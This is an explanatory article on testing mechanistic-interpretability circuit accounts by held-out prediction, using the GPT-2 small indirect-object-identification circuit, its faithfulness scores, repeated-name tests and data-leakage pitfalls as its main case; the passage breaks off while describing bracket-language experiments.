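# Held-out prediction as a test of circuit explanations in neural networks

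## Circuit accounts and what it means for one to predict

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. One of its main products is the circuit, a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. A circuit account is the researchers' explanation, in words, a diagram or an algorithm, of what each part does and how the parts work together.

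A circuit account is readable if a person can follow it. It is predictive if that person can use it to predict, more accurately than with simple rules of thumb, what the model will do on new inputs or after an experimenter has altered parts of the model. Readers easily mistake a readable account for a predictive one, because a clear explanation of familiar examples makes them feel they can predict the next one. In held-out prediction, researchers test an account by using it to predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody used to find the circuit or write the account, then running the model and comparing the results.

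The most closely studied circuit explanation concerns a small grammatical skill of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the skill to 26 of the model's parts and described what each kind of part does. Other researchers have been re-testing the result since.

### Tokens, logits, heads and the residual stream

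A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A standard formula converts logits into probabilities. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 3.56 higher than another's is about 35 times as probable.

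GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Most circuit research describes the subsequent computation the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. Each token position has a running total, the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Every layer computes something from the total and adds the result back in. The logits for the next token come from the total at the last position, after the last layer. Because the layers only add to the total, researchers can study what any single part contributed, and an early part can directly affect a much later one.

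A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer consists of attention heads that run in parallel, and these heads are the only parts of the model that move information between token positions. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has twelve attention layers with twelve heads each, for a total of 144 heads. "Head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

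A head forms a query at the current position and a key at each position up to and including it. The match between query and key determines how much weight, or attention, each token gets. The head then combines information from those tokens (their values) according to the weights and adds the result to the current position's total. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. For any head, one can therefore find out where it attends and what it writes, and then easily describe both in plain words.

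### Circuits and ablation

A transformer is a graph, since every part can feed every later part through the residual stream. In the usual current definition, given in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, an edge runs wherever one part's output can reach another, and a circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. The word "responsible" needs some care, because in the paper's tests on six tasks and five recent models, knocking out the heads and MLP blocks in one task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as knocking out another task's circuit did.

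Researchers establish a part's responsibility by ablation, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and measuring what changes. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the part's average output over some set of texts (mean ablation), or its output on a different input (resample ablation). A newer variant, optimal ablation, learns the constant that disturbs the model least. *Thinking Sparks!*, a 2025 paper on attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by treating a head's output as its average plus a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the average.

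The choice of texts to average over matters just as much. Suppose a head signals that some name has occurred twice, and every text in the reference set repeats a name. The average then still carries the signal, so ablating the head will seem to have no effect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a related problem in deliberately simplified transformers. The prompts came in pairs that shared a variable name, so swapping activations within a pair could not reveal the parts of the model that copy the name.

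### The account of indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the two occurrences of John's name, and END is the last position, where the model must produce its answer.

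The sentences came from 15 templates. Each template joins two names with "and", sets a scene, then repeats one of the names as the subject of an action directed at the other person. In thirteen templates the subject gives something or intends to, and in the other two the subject says something after an argument. Each template has two versions, which differ in which name comes first. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects came from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object was a single token.

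Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit difference, its logit for IO minus its logit for S, which is positive when the right name has the higher logit. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and it was positive in 99.3% of them. The average probability of IO was only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens. The account explains only the choice between the two names, not everything the model might write at that point.

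The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

To find the heads that carry this out, the team worked backwards from the logits using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output, along chosen routes only, with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They considered a route important if this greatly reduced the logit difference. They found 26 heads in seven classes. Each head counts only at the position where it matters, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

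| Class | Heads | Role in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after S1, record that S came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and record where the repeated name stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, find the token after S1 through the Previous Token heads' record, and so also locate S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, attend to S2 and steer the Name Movers' queries away from S |
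| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attend to the name still standing and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At END, attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when an experimenter removes the Name Movers |

In the example, the model detects at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where. At the final "to", the S-Inhibition heads use this information to direct the Name Movers' attention away from both occurrences of "John". The Name Movers then copy the remaining name, "Mary".

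There is good evidence for some of these descriptions of what heads do. The Name Movers put 0.59 of their attention on IO on average. When Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover attending only to one name, that name was among the five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested several heads on sequences of random tokens repeated in the same order. The two Previous Token heads scored highest of all 144 heads at attending one token back. Two of the Induction heads and two of the Duplicate Token heads also behaved as their names suggest, but the third Duplicate Token head, 0.10, did not.

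The most elaborate experiment concerned the S-Inhibition heads, which could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To tell which, the team replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences in which the name, the position or both were wrong. The resulting logit differences were close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of name. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. That is a good fit, but the two coefficients were fitted to the same six averages, so it doesn't show that the formula can predict new results.

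The account also has gaps, most of which Wang and colleagues pointed out. They did not work out why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the position signal is encoded. The three steps leave out the Negative Name Movers, which push against the right answer; the team guessed that these heads reduce the loss when the model is wrong. The biggest omission is the MLP layers. Removing all of them after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so that the model favours the wrong name, yet those layers have no role in the account.

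### Model, subgraph and account

To validate the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it and ran the model. They computed the averages over sentences from the same templates with three different names, so that the averages would carry no information about a repeated name. Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's mean logit difference, F(C), is to the full model's, F(M). The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, or 13% of F(M), which was 3.56. The often-quoted figure of 87% is the remainder. The test sentences came from the same 15 templates that the team had used to find the circuit.

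"The IOI circuit" can mean any of three things. The first is GPT-2 small itself, doing IOI with everything switched on. The second is the subgraph, a program a computer can still run, made up of the 26 heads at their positions plus all the MLP layers, with the other heads frozen at their averages. The third is the account, written in English, which consists of the three steps and the table of roles. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the usual workflow in these terms: researchers first isolate the part of the model that drives the behaviour, then attach an interpretation to it. They add that the first step can be made rigorous, while the second still takes a lot of manual effort.

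Faithfulness compares the model with the subgraph and does not use the account. If someone relabelled the Duplicate Token heads as detectors of male names and rewrote the three steps to match, the new account would be wrong, but the gap would still be 0.46. The 87% is evidence that these heads, with the MLP layers, suffice for most of the logit difference on these templates, but not that "drop every name that occurs more than once" describes what they do. Any support for that description comes from the attention patterns, the copying scores and the patching experiments.

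A much newer method has the same weakness. Natural language autoencoders describe a model's internal state in a sentence, then score the sentence by how well a second network can reconstruct the state from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a sentence claiming that the state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second claim may get credit without being tested, because replacing it with a false statement of purpose would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

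Faithfulness is a limited measure even of how closely a circuit matches the model. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the Negative and Backup Name Movers and the less clear-cut members of two other classes. Its gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but they preferred the larger circuit because it behaved more like the model when they removed further parts from both. The score also depends on the type of ablation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) reran the 26 heads on fresh sentences from the same template families, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit 0. The circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. The mean-ablated circuit gave the model's answer on only 15.2% of the sentences that the model gets wrong, which an average over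 mostly easy cases can hide.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. One could test the account the way Wang and colleagues tested the subgraph, carrying out its three steps by hand. On the templates, the steps always yield IO and the model prefers IO 99.3% of the time, so the account scores 99.3%. This score is less impressive when compared with the scores of other rules.

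### Why fitting is easy, and what counts as predicting

The rules "choose the name that is not the last one mentioned" and "choose the name that occurs least often" also give IO on every template. These are different algorithms and a model would need different machinery to run each, but they can't be distinguished using the 15 templates. The algorithms give different results when the recipient's name occurs a second time before the final clause, a case that Wang and colleagues later tried. Dropping the repeated names then leaves nobody, counting gives a tie, and avoiding the last-mentioned name still gives the recipient.

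Looking inside a model does not always rule out rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough for them to list every candidate circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average 535.8 interpretations as a chain of logic gates, all consistent with the neurons' actual activity. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median count from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once lowered the count but still left more than one explanation.

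These are toy networks, and a language model has to do far more varied things than compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Researchers have already run into it in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and published contradictory mechanisms, each apparently valid.

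Fitting known examples is weak evidence that a circuit account is correct, for two reasons. First, different functions can agree on the same examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit can match the model's output on a single input and compute something vastly different on every other input. Testing more inputs of one kind makes coincidental agreement less likely, but only for inputs of that kind. Second, whoever writes the account has already seen the examples and can adjust the wording until it covers them.

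Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a distinction from the philosophy of science between accuracy and fruitfulness. An explanation's accuracy is the probability it assigns to the data available when it was developed, and its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data that was not available then. The two kinds of data correspond to training and test sets in machine learning. The new data may come from the same source as the old, or researchers may look for unfamiliar cases that could refute the theory. They rated the main interpretability methods against their list of explanatory virtues, and circuit analysis did well on accuracy and badly on fruitfulness. The rating is a judgement about what the method focuses on and is not based on measurements, but it fits the history of the IOI account, whose main results all come from the templates.

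One possible criterion is that an account explains a behaviour to the extent that it makes correct, non-trivial predictions about inputs or interventions it was not fitted to. The criterion includes interventions because two accounts can predict the same output for every input but different effects from removing the S-Inhibition heads. It also assumes that a person can follow the account, since a second copy of GPT-2 small would predict the first perfectly without explaining its behaviour.

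Predicting that GPT-2 small will always answer correctly is right 99.3% of the time on the templates and requires no knowledge of attention heads. To make a non-trivial prediction, the account has to identify sentences on which the model will fail, hold up on sentences with a different structure, or forecast the effect of an ablation. It also has to be specific enough to make such predictions. Suppose Mary, John and Anna went to the store, and John gave a drink to somebody. Dropping the repeated name leaves both Mary and Anna. The three steps don't determine which name the model will produce, and neither do the seven role descriptions until somebody commits to a reading of them.

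## Writing down what an account predicts before running the model

To commit to a reading of a circuit account, a researcher must write down what it implies for particular inputs, in enough detail that someone outside the project could run the model and check the prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field so that an explanation must yield testable predictions to count as a valid mechanistic explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists three requirements for a claim to be refutable: a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. It adds that many current interpretations do not meet these requirements.

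The work comes in five steps:

1. State which inputs the account covers.
2. Turn each sentence of the account into a rule that gives an output for any of those inputs.
3. Mark the inputs for which a rule gives no output, or for which the wording allows more than one rule.
4. Fix the direction of each expected effect and, if possible, its size.
5. Put all of this on record before running the model on the new inputs.

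IOI prompts in which the recipient's name also occurs twice are a good case for trying out written predictions. An example is "John and Mary went to the park. Mary was tired. John gave a ball to", which a human reader would still complete with "Mary". Such prompts are easy to write, the published account is unclear about them, and researchers have run GPT-2 small on them at least three times.

### Does the account cover these prompts?

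Wang and colleagues begin their three steps by finding all the names "in the sentence". Here "sentence" has to mean the whole prompt, because nine of the 15 original templates have a full stop in the middle. The step therefore also applies to the park example, which is three sentences long. The wording doesn't limit how often a name may occur.

Wang and colleagues were inconsistent about the scope of their account. They used their knowledge of the circuit to design prompts with a repeated recipient, which only makes sense if the account applies to such prompts. They then noticed an unfamiliar attention pattern on those prompts and described it as "beyond the analysis" they had presented. If they had written down the scope beforehand, they would have had to decide whether it included repeated recipients. The account can be wrong about those prompts only if it covers them, but without them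 it covers little more than the templates and can't be used to predict anything new.

The order of the names also belongs in the scope statement. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a set of IOI prompts and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to which name came first, and they did not clearly group further by the prompts' 15 wordings. An average over both orders could therefore hide a failure in one of them, so it is safer to write a separate prediction for each.

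### Three rules that agree on the templates

Turning the account into a rule is hard because the published wordings differ. Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm in their introduction as "predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause". Two sections later, they give the central step as "Remove all names that are duplicated". A teaching notebook from TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, gives the rule as "Predict the name that is not duplicated". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) defines the indirect object as the name that appears once, so under its definition the park example has no indirect object.

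At least three rules fit the templates equally well:

- The dropping rule removes every repeated name, which leaves no answer in the park example.
- The counting rule removes only the most frequent name. The park example is a tie, but if "Mary" occurs three times, the rule outputs "John", which is wrong.
- The subject rule outputs the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The answer is "Mary", however many times either name occurs.

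Wang and colleagues explicitly claim that the circuit implements the dropping rule. The wording in their introduction comes from a passage on why they chose the task, and may describe the task more than the model. They don't propose the counting rule, but a defender of the account might adopt it after seeing the dropping rule fail. That is a reason to write the counting rule down in advance and test its predictions separately.

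The descriptions of individual heads are ambiguous in a different way. Wang and colleagues found the duplicate detectors working at S2, the second "John", but their templates never contained a second "Mary". The same heads might do the same job there, or they might do it only at S2, and these two readings lead to different predictions.

| | Same job at the second "Mary" | Job limited to S2 |
|---|---|---|
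| Duplicate Token heads | Attend from the second "Mary" back to the first | No signal about "Mary" |
| S-Inhibition heads | Attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John" | Attend to the second "John" |
| Name Movers | Attend about equally to both names | Attend to "Mary", as on the templates |
| Logit difference | Near 0 | Near its usual 3.55 |

The middle column is the dropping rule in mechanical form, and the right-hand column gives the same answer as the subject rule. Someone who accepts the whole published account could therefore still predict anything from a tie to no change.

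### Inputs for which a rule gives no answer

When a rule gives no answer for an input, the researcher can either declare the input unscoreable or add a fallback, as long as they choose before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may decide afterward that the rule implied whatever the model did. A fallback might be that with no name left, the model will pick between the two at random, so S wins about half the time. Adding a fallback is more useful because it gives a prediction that can fail.

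*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive a language model's pretraining, has a good format for recording predictions. Its ledger lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and unscoreable entries were never changed to passed or failed. The paper uses "unscoreable" only when the measurement or the intervention failed a validity check, but the label would work equally well for cases an account doesn't cover.

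Inputs for which an account makes no scoreable prediction still have to count toward the total. An account that gives the right answer for ten prompts out of 100 and no answer for the other 90 is never wrong, but it is of very little use. Reporting the share of inputs covered alongside the share predicted correctly shows how much the account leaves out.

### Fixing the size of the effect and freezing the record

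Predicting that the model will do worse when the recipient's name appears twice is a weak test, because any extra sentence might make the model do worse. The prediction should therefore specify a comparison, such as the same extra sentence with the subject's name in it, and how large a difference would count.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds and gives "this circuit implements indirect-object identification" as an example of a claim that is meaningful but that nobody can strictly verify. If a claim misses a threshold set in advance, researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker one that the data happen to support. The paper credits this practice with three of its most useful results, because the failures were unambiguous.

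Automated research can require a written prediction before each experiment. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an AI agent that has formed a hypothesis about a model component must fill in a plan before anyone generates code for the experiment. The plan has one field for the specific prediction being tested and another for the results expected if the hypothesis is correct. The experiment must also be an intervention, and looking at attention patterns is not enough.

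*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, gives a fuller example. For each model, the researchers wrote a short document that fixed the data split, the layers to test, the intervention recipe, and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. Before computing any result on held-out data, they locked the document with a commit in git, a system that records successive versions of files. They did this because a researcher who measures enough things will eventually find one that looks like a success.

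*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) applied the same discipline to GPT-2 small and IOI. Before the first run, the study recorded hashes of the prompts, the collection program and the analysis script, so that any later edit could be detected. It used eight of Wang and colleagues' templates, each with a first clause that had not appeared in the study's earlier data, and drew three prompts from each. Measuring 24 pairs of heads per prompt gave 576 measurements, but the study treated the eight templates as the unit of inference. A repeated-recipient test should also use templates, not prompts, as its unit of inference.

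A hash shows that nobody changed the file afterwards, but researchers could still have checked the results beforehand, since GPT-2 small runs on a laptop. A better safeguard is to register the prediction before generating the test data, as Bugaud requires in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. In a trial on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds. This is reassuring about the method, because a test that every hypothesis passes can't separate good hypotheses from bad ones. For IOI, researchers could file the prediction first and then have somebody else write the new templates.

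### The original test: an extra sentence about the recipient

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model tells the two names apart by detecting a duplicate, then duplicating both should make it worse at telling them apart. They inserted one of five short sentences about Mary between the opening and the final clause, for instance that Mary had had a good day or was tired. As a control, they used the subject's name in the same sentences, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

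On ordinary IOI prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.55, and S had the higher logit 0.7% of the time. Adding a sentence about S improved these figures slightly, to 3.64 and 0.4%. Adding a sentence about IO cut the logit difference to 1.23, and S had the higher logit 23.4% of the time. The results for the control prompts, which add the sentence about S, rule out the explanation that any extra sentence disrupts the model. They don't help choose between the three rules, because all three give the right answer for those prompts.

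Under the dropping rule, with a random guess as the fallback, the logit difference should be around 0 and S should win about 50% of the time. The measured logit difference of 1.23 was 65% of the way from its normal value to zero, but the share of S wins moved only 46% of the way from its normal value to a half. A prediction that the result would be "closer to a coin toss than to normal" would therefore be right on the first measure and wrong on the second, so a prediction has to specify both the measure and the size of the change.

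The probability of the right name also fell, from 49% to 36%, while the control raised it to 59%. No version of the account predicts these figures.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the prompts were simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. They also reported that the S-Inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, which fits the idea that the circuit has the same function at both positions, but they did not work out the mechanism.

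### S2 Hacking: how the subgraph came to beat the model

In 2024 a second team ran GPT-2 small and the 26-head subgraph on two sets of prompts, DoubleIO, where the recipient's name occurs twice, and TripleIO, where it occurs three times. They expected the algorithm to fail whenever both names repeat. On average, the model still gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name, by 2.118 on DoubleIO and 1.227 on TripleIO. In one example prompt, three added words left the algorithm without an answer, but the model gave the correct name with about 89% confidence.

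The subgraph's logit difference was even higher, at 2.722 on DoubleIO and 3.174 on TripleIO. The team reported faithfulness as the subgraph's score divided by the model's, which gives 1.285 and 2.586. A ratio above 1 is as much a mismatch as a ratio below 1. By the measure Wang and colleagues used, the gap between the subgraph and the model is 28.5% of the model's logit difference on DoubleIO and 159% on TripleIO, compared with 13% on the original templates. Adding a third "Mary" also lowers the model's logit difference but raises the subgraph's.

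The team called the cause S2 Hacking. It follows from how an experimenter runs a subgraph:

1. In the full model, every head operates at every position. The duplicate detectors can match the second "John" with the first, and they can also match the second "Mary" with the first.
2. To run the subgraph, the experimenter keeps the Duplicate Token and Induction heads at S2 only. Everywhere else, an average replaces their output.
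3. The average contains no signal that this particular prompt repeats "Mary". The signal that it repeats "John" survives, because S2 is the one position where the detectors still work.
4. The S-Inhibition heads, at the end of the prompt, can therefore pass on a duplicate signal about John but not about Mary.
5. The Name Movers turn away from "John" and copy "Mary", with less working against that choice than in the full model.

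The subgraph gets the right answer because the people who defined it limited duplicate detection to S2. This was sensible because S is the only name that repeats in the templates. In effect, the subgraph is the right-hand column of the earlier table. But the limit was imposed by ablation, and the full model does not have it. A high score for the subgraph on these prompts is therefore no evidence that GPT-2 small solves them in the same way.

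The hidden assumption is that nothing at positions outside the circuit affects the choice of name. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state such assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. If Wang and colleagues had listed this assumption, a prompt with a second "Mary" would have been the obvious way to test it. Omitted computation also matters on ordinary IOI prompts. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 more combinations of head and position, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%.

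### "Mary Park": detection without much suppression

In August 2026, a contributor to an online research forum tested a subtler repetition, in which the recipient's name appeared a second time as part of a place name. For example, John and Mary went to "Mary Park" before John gave somebody a drink. Each control prompt was identical except that the place had a name like "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names produced 128 matched pairs of prompts.

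The second "Mary" lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average. The effect varied a lot between pairs (standard deviation 0.84), but with 128 pairs the average was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0024). The repeat hardly changed how often GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher, which was 95.4% of the time in the control prompts and 94.5% in those with the repeat.

At the "Mary" of "Mary Park", the Duplicate Token heads put between 0.53 and 0.57 of their attention on the earlier "Mary", compared with 0.001 or less in the control prompts. So they did the same thing at the new position as they do at S2, as predicted in the middle column of the earlier table. But the S-Inhibition heads, which are the next stage, mostly kept attending to S2, although two of them shifted noticeably towards the repeat. The Name Movers still attended mainly to the recipient. The Negative Name Movers shifted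 towards the repeat much more than the ordinary ones did, and the contributor had no explanation for that.

These observations only show where heads attend, with no ablation or patching, so they can't establish what caused the drop of 0.23. But they cast doubt on the step "Remove all names that are duplicated", which combines detecting a duplicate and suppressing it into one operation. Here the model detected the second "Mary" but did little to suppress it.

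Research on how the skill develops during training supports the same conclusion. *Detection Without Suppression* followed models through a phase in which their IOI accuracy drops below chance before it recovers. During the dip in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, IOI accuracy was 41%, yet a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy from the model's internal state at S2 whether the name was a duplicate. The classifier already reached about 89% on the untrained network, so the 99% is less striking than it sounds. An intervention gives stronger evidence. Replacing S2 with a name that was not a duplicate raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after the recovery, which means that the repeated name at first favored the wrong answer and only later counted against it.

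### Support or discrepancy?

The table compares the three rules with the behavior of the subgraph and the model. The subgraph's figure for the original templates is the model's 3.56 minus the gap of 0.46.

| Prompts | Dropping rule | Counting rule | Subject rule | Subgraph's logit difference | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | IO | IO | IO | 3.10 | 3.56; S wins 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about S | IO | IO | IO | Not reported | 3.64; S wins 0.4% |
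| Extra sentence about IO | No answer | Tie | IO | Not reported | 1.23; S wins 23.4% |
| DoubleIO | No answer | Tie | IO | 2.722 | 2.118 |
| TripleIO | No answer | S | IO | 3.174 | 1.227 |
| "Mary Park" | No answer | Tie | IO | Not reported | 0.23 below control; S wins 5.5%, against 4.6% in control |

The rows come from different templates, so comparisons between them are rough. The forum control prompts were harder for the model than the original templates. The DoubleIO score of 2.118 is well above the 1.23 that Wang and colleagues measured, even though "Mary" occurs twice in both.

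Wang and colleagues presented their result as a success for the circuit analysis. They had used it to design prompts that would mislead the model, and the rate of wrong choices rose more than 30-fold, from 0.7% to 23.4%. Under the algorithm as written, the model should have no way to choose, so the 2024 team counted its usually correct choices as a discrepancy. Wang and colleagues' own figures show the same discrepancy, since the model preferred the right name in 76.6% of the prompts where the dropping rule gives no answer. The two teams hardly disagree about what GPT-2 small does. Wang and colleagues compared it with the model's normal performance, the 2024 team compared it with the failure that the algorithm implies, and nobody had fixed in advance which comparison would be used to judge the circuit analysis.

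Suppose somebody had. The thresholds below are only an illustration, since anyone who sets them now knows the results.

For the dropping rule with a random fallback, a reasonable forecast for the extra IO sentence would be that S wins between 40% and 60% of the time. S won 23.4% of the time, so that forecast fails. For the subject rule, a forecast might have been that the logit difference would stay within 0.5 of its normal value. That fails badly on the extra IO sentence and passes on "Mary Park". Under the counting rule, the logit difference on TripleIO must be negative, but the model's was 1.227. A directional forecast, that a second "Mary" lowers the logit difference, passes with both the extra sentence and "Mary Park". It is a weak test, though, because it passes on "Mary Park" even though the effect there is too small to change more than about one choice in a hundred.

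Based on these figures, the dropping rule that the circuit was supposed to implement incorrectly describes what GPT-2 small does when both names repeat. There is some support for the looser idea that repetition counts against a name, but another factor usually outweighs this effect, and none of the three steps includes such a factor. It may be position, since Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads pass on position as well as the name, though they left this out of their English summary.

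The original drop of 2.32 was about ten times the forum's 0.23. In "Mary was tired", Mary is the subject of a sentence, whereas in "Mary Park" the name only labels a place. Perhaps the model suppresses recent subjects more than repeated names, or perhaps the difference comes from the templates. A test could keep a single set of templates and add "Mary" as a subject, as an object ("Everyone was pleased with Mary") or as part of a place name. If repetition causes the drop, all three additions should lower the logit difference by similar amounts. If being a subject causes it, the first should lower the logit difference by, say, at least three times as much as either of the others.

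## Choosing inputs the account was not built on

The prompts with a second "Mary" were designed to be a hard test of the IOI account. Most held-out inputs are easier tests. If a researcher replaces "Mary" with "Alice" in one of the original templates, the prompt is new, but almost any account that worked before will work again. The table ranks test sets from weak to strong.

| Test set | IOI example | What a wrong prediction would reveal |
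|---|---|---|
| New words | An original template with names that nobody used in finding the circuit | The account depends on particular words |
| New templates | "Mary and John shared a taxi, and at the station John handed the receipt to" | It depends on the original wording, or on names standing at fixed positions |
| Changed structure | The taxi sentence with a long aside in the middle, or with a third passenger | It depends on length, distance or the number of names |
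| Diagnostic inputs | A prompt with three "Mary"s, where the counting rule gives "John" and the subject rule gives "Mary" | Which of the rival accounts is wrong |

New words can rule out an account that is tied to certain names, but they can't distinguish between the dropping, counting and subject rules. New templates and changed structure are both off-template tests, but they are worth distinguishing because a completely rewritten sentence can still have two names, one repetition and about the same length.

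Diagnostic inputs come last because researchers choose them with rival accounts in mind. These inputs can look ordinary; the "Mary Park" prompts differed from their controls by one word. If all the rival accounts imply the same output for a bizarre prompt, testing it might show that they are all wrong, but it can't help researchers choose between them.

### How test inputs leak into an account

A held-out input loses its value if information about it gets into the account, a problem machine-learning researchers call leakage. Leakage most often comes from shared templates. If a researcher generates thousands of prompts from 15 templates and splits them at random, every template appears in both sets, and only the words filling the templates are new in the test set.

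Holding out whole templates helps only if the templates differ substantially. The IOI data in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* has one template that produces "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" and another that produces "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". These are so similar that testing an account on one after building it on the other involves almost nothing new, so the two belong on the same side of the split.

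Names can also leak from the training data into the held-out data. Zhang and colleagues divided 60,000 IOI prompts by unordered pair of names, so if "Mary and John" appeared in the training data, "John and Mary" could not appear in the validation data. They used both sets to choose which combinations of head and position to add to the circuit, then fixed that choice before they tested the circuit on 26,000 further prompts. Splitting by pairs still allows "Mary" to appear in both sets with different partners, so splitting by individual names would be stricter. The model gets only 225 of the 26,000 prompts wrong, and any conclusion about its errors rests on those few examples.

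The inputs used for ablation averages are easier to overlook. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, the choice of "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They found their circuit on 400 pairs of such sentences and tested it on separate pairs. They took the ablation averages for this sentence pattern from the training pairs, but they took the averages for the other patterns from the test pairs. Each test sentence of those patterns therefore contributed to the average that replaced its own activations, and the simplest pattern had only 32 test pairs. The overlap probably has little effect, and it matters for only one of their two measures, because the other swaps activations within a pair and needs no averages. Still, they could easily have set aside some sentences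 of each new pattern for the averages.

The most damaging leak is through the person who writes the account. If the writer sees the account fail on prompts with a second "Mary" and then adds a clause about recent subjects, those prompts have been used to write the account, and testing it requires new ones. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, dealt with a similar problem in automated circuit discovery by using 70% of their prompts to find circuits, 15% to choose how heavily to prune, and the last 15% for the final evaluation. A similar split would work for a written account, with one set of prompts for as many revisions as necessary and another used only once, for the final test.

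### What a random split misses: experiments with brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed how much can depend on the choice of test set. They used a Dyck language, whose sentences are strings of balanced brackets. Every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type, and pairs may nest but not cross, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. Their version had 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open, which may be far back.

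They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on 200,000 sentences. They then tested how well the models predicted closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their partners, on three kinds of held-out sentence:

- **Seen structure.** The sequence of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, but with different bracket types.
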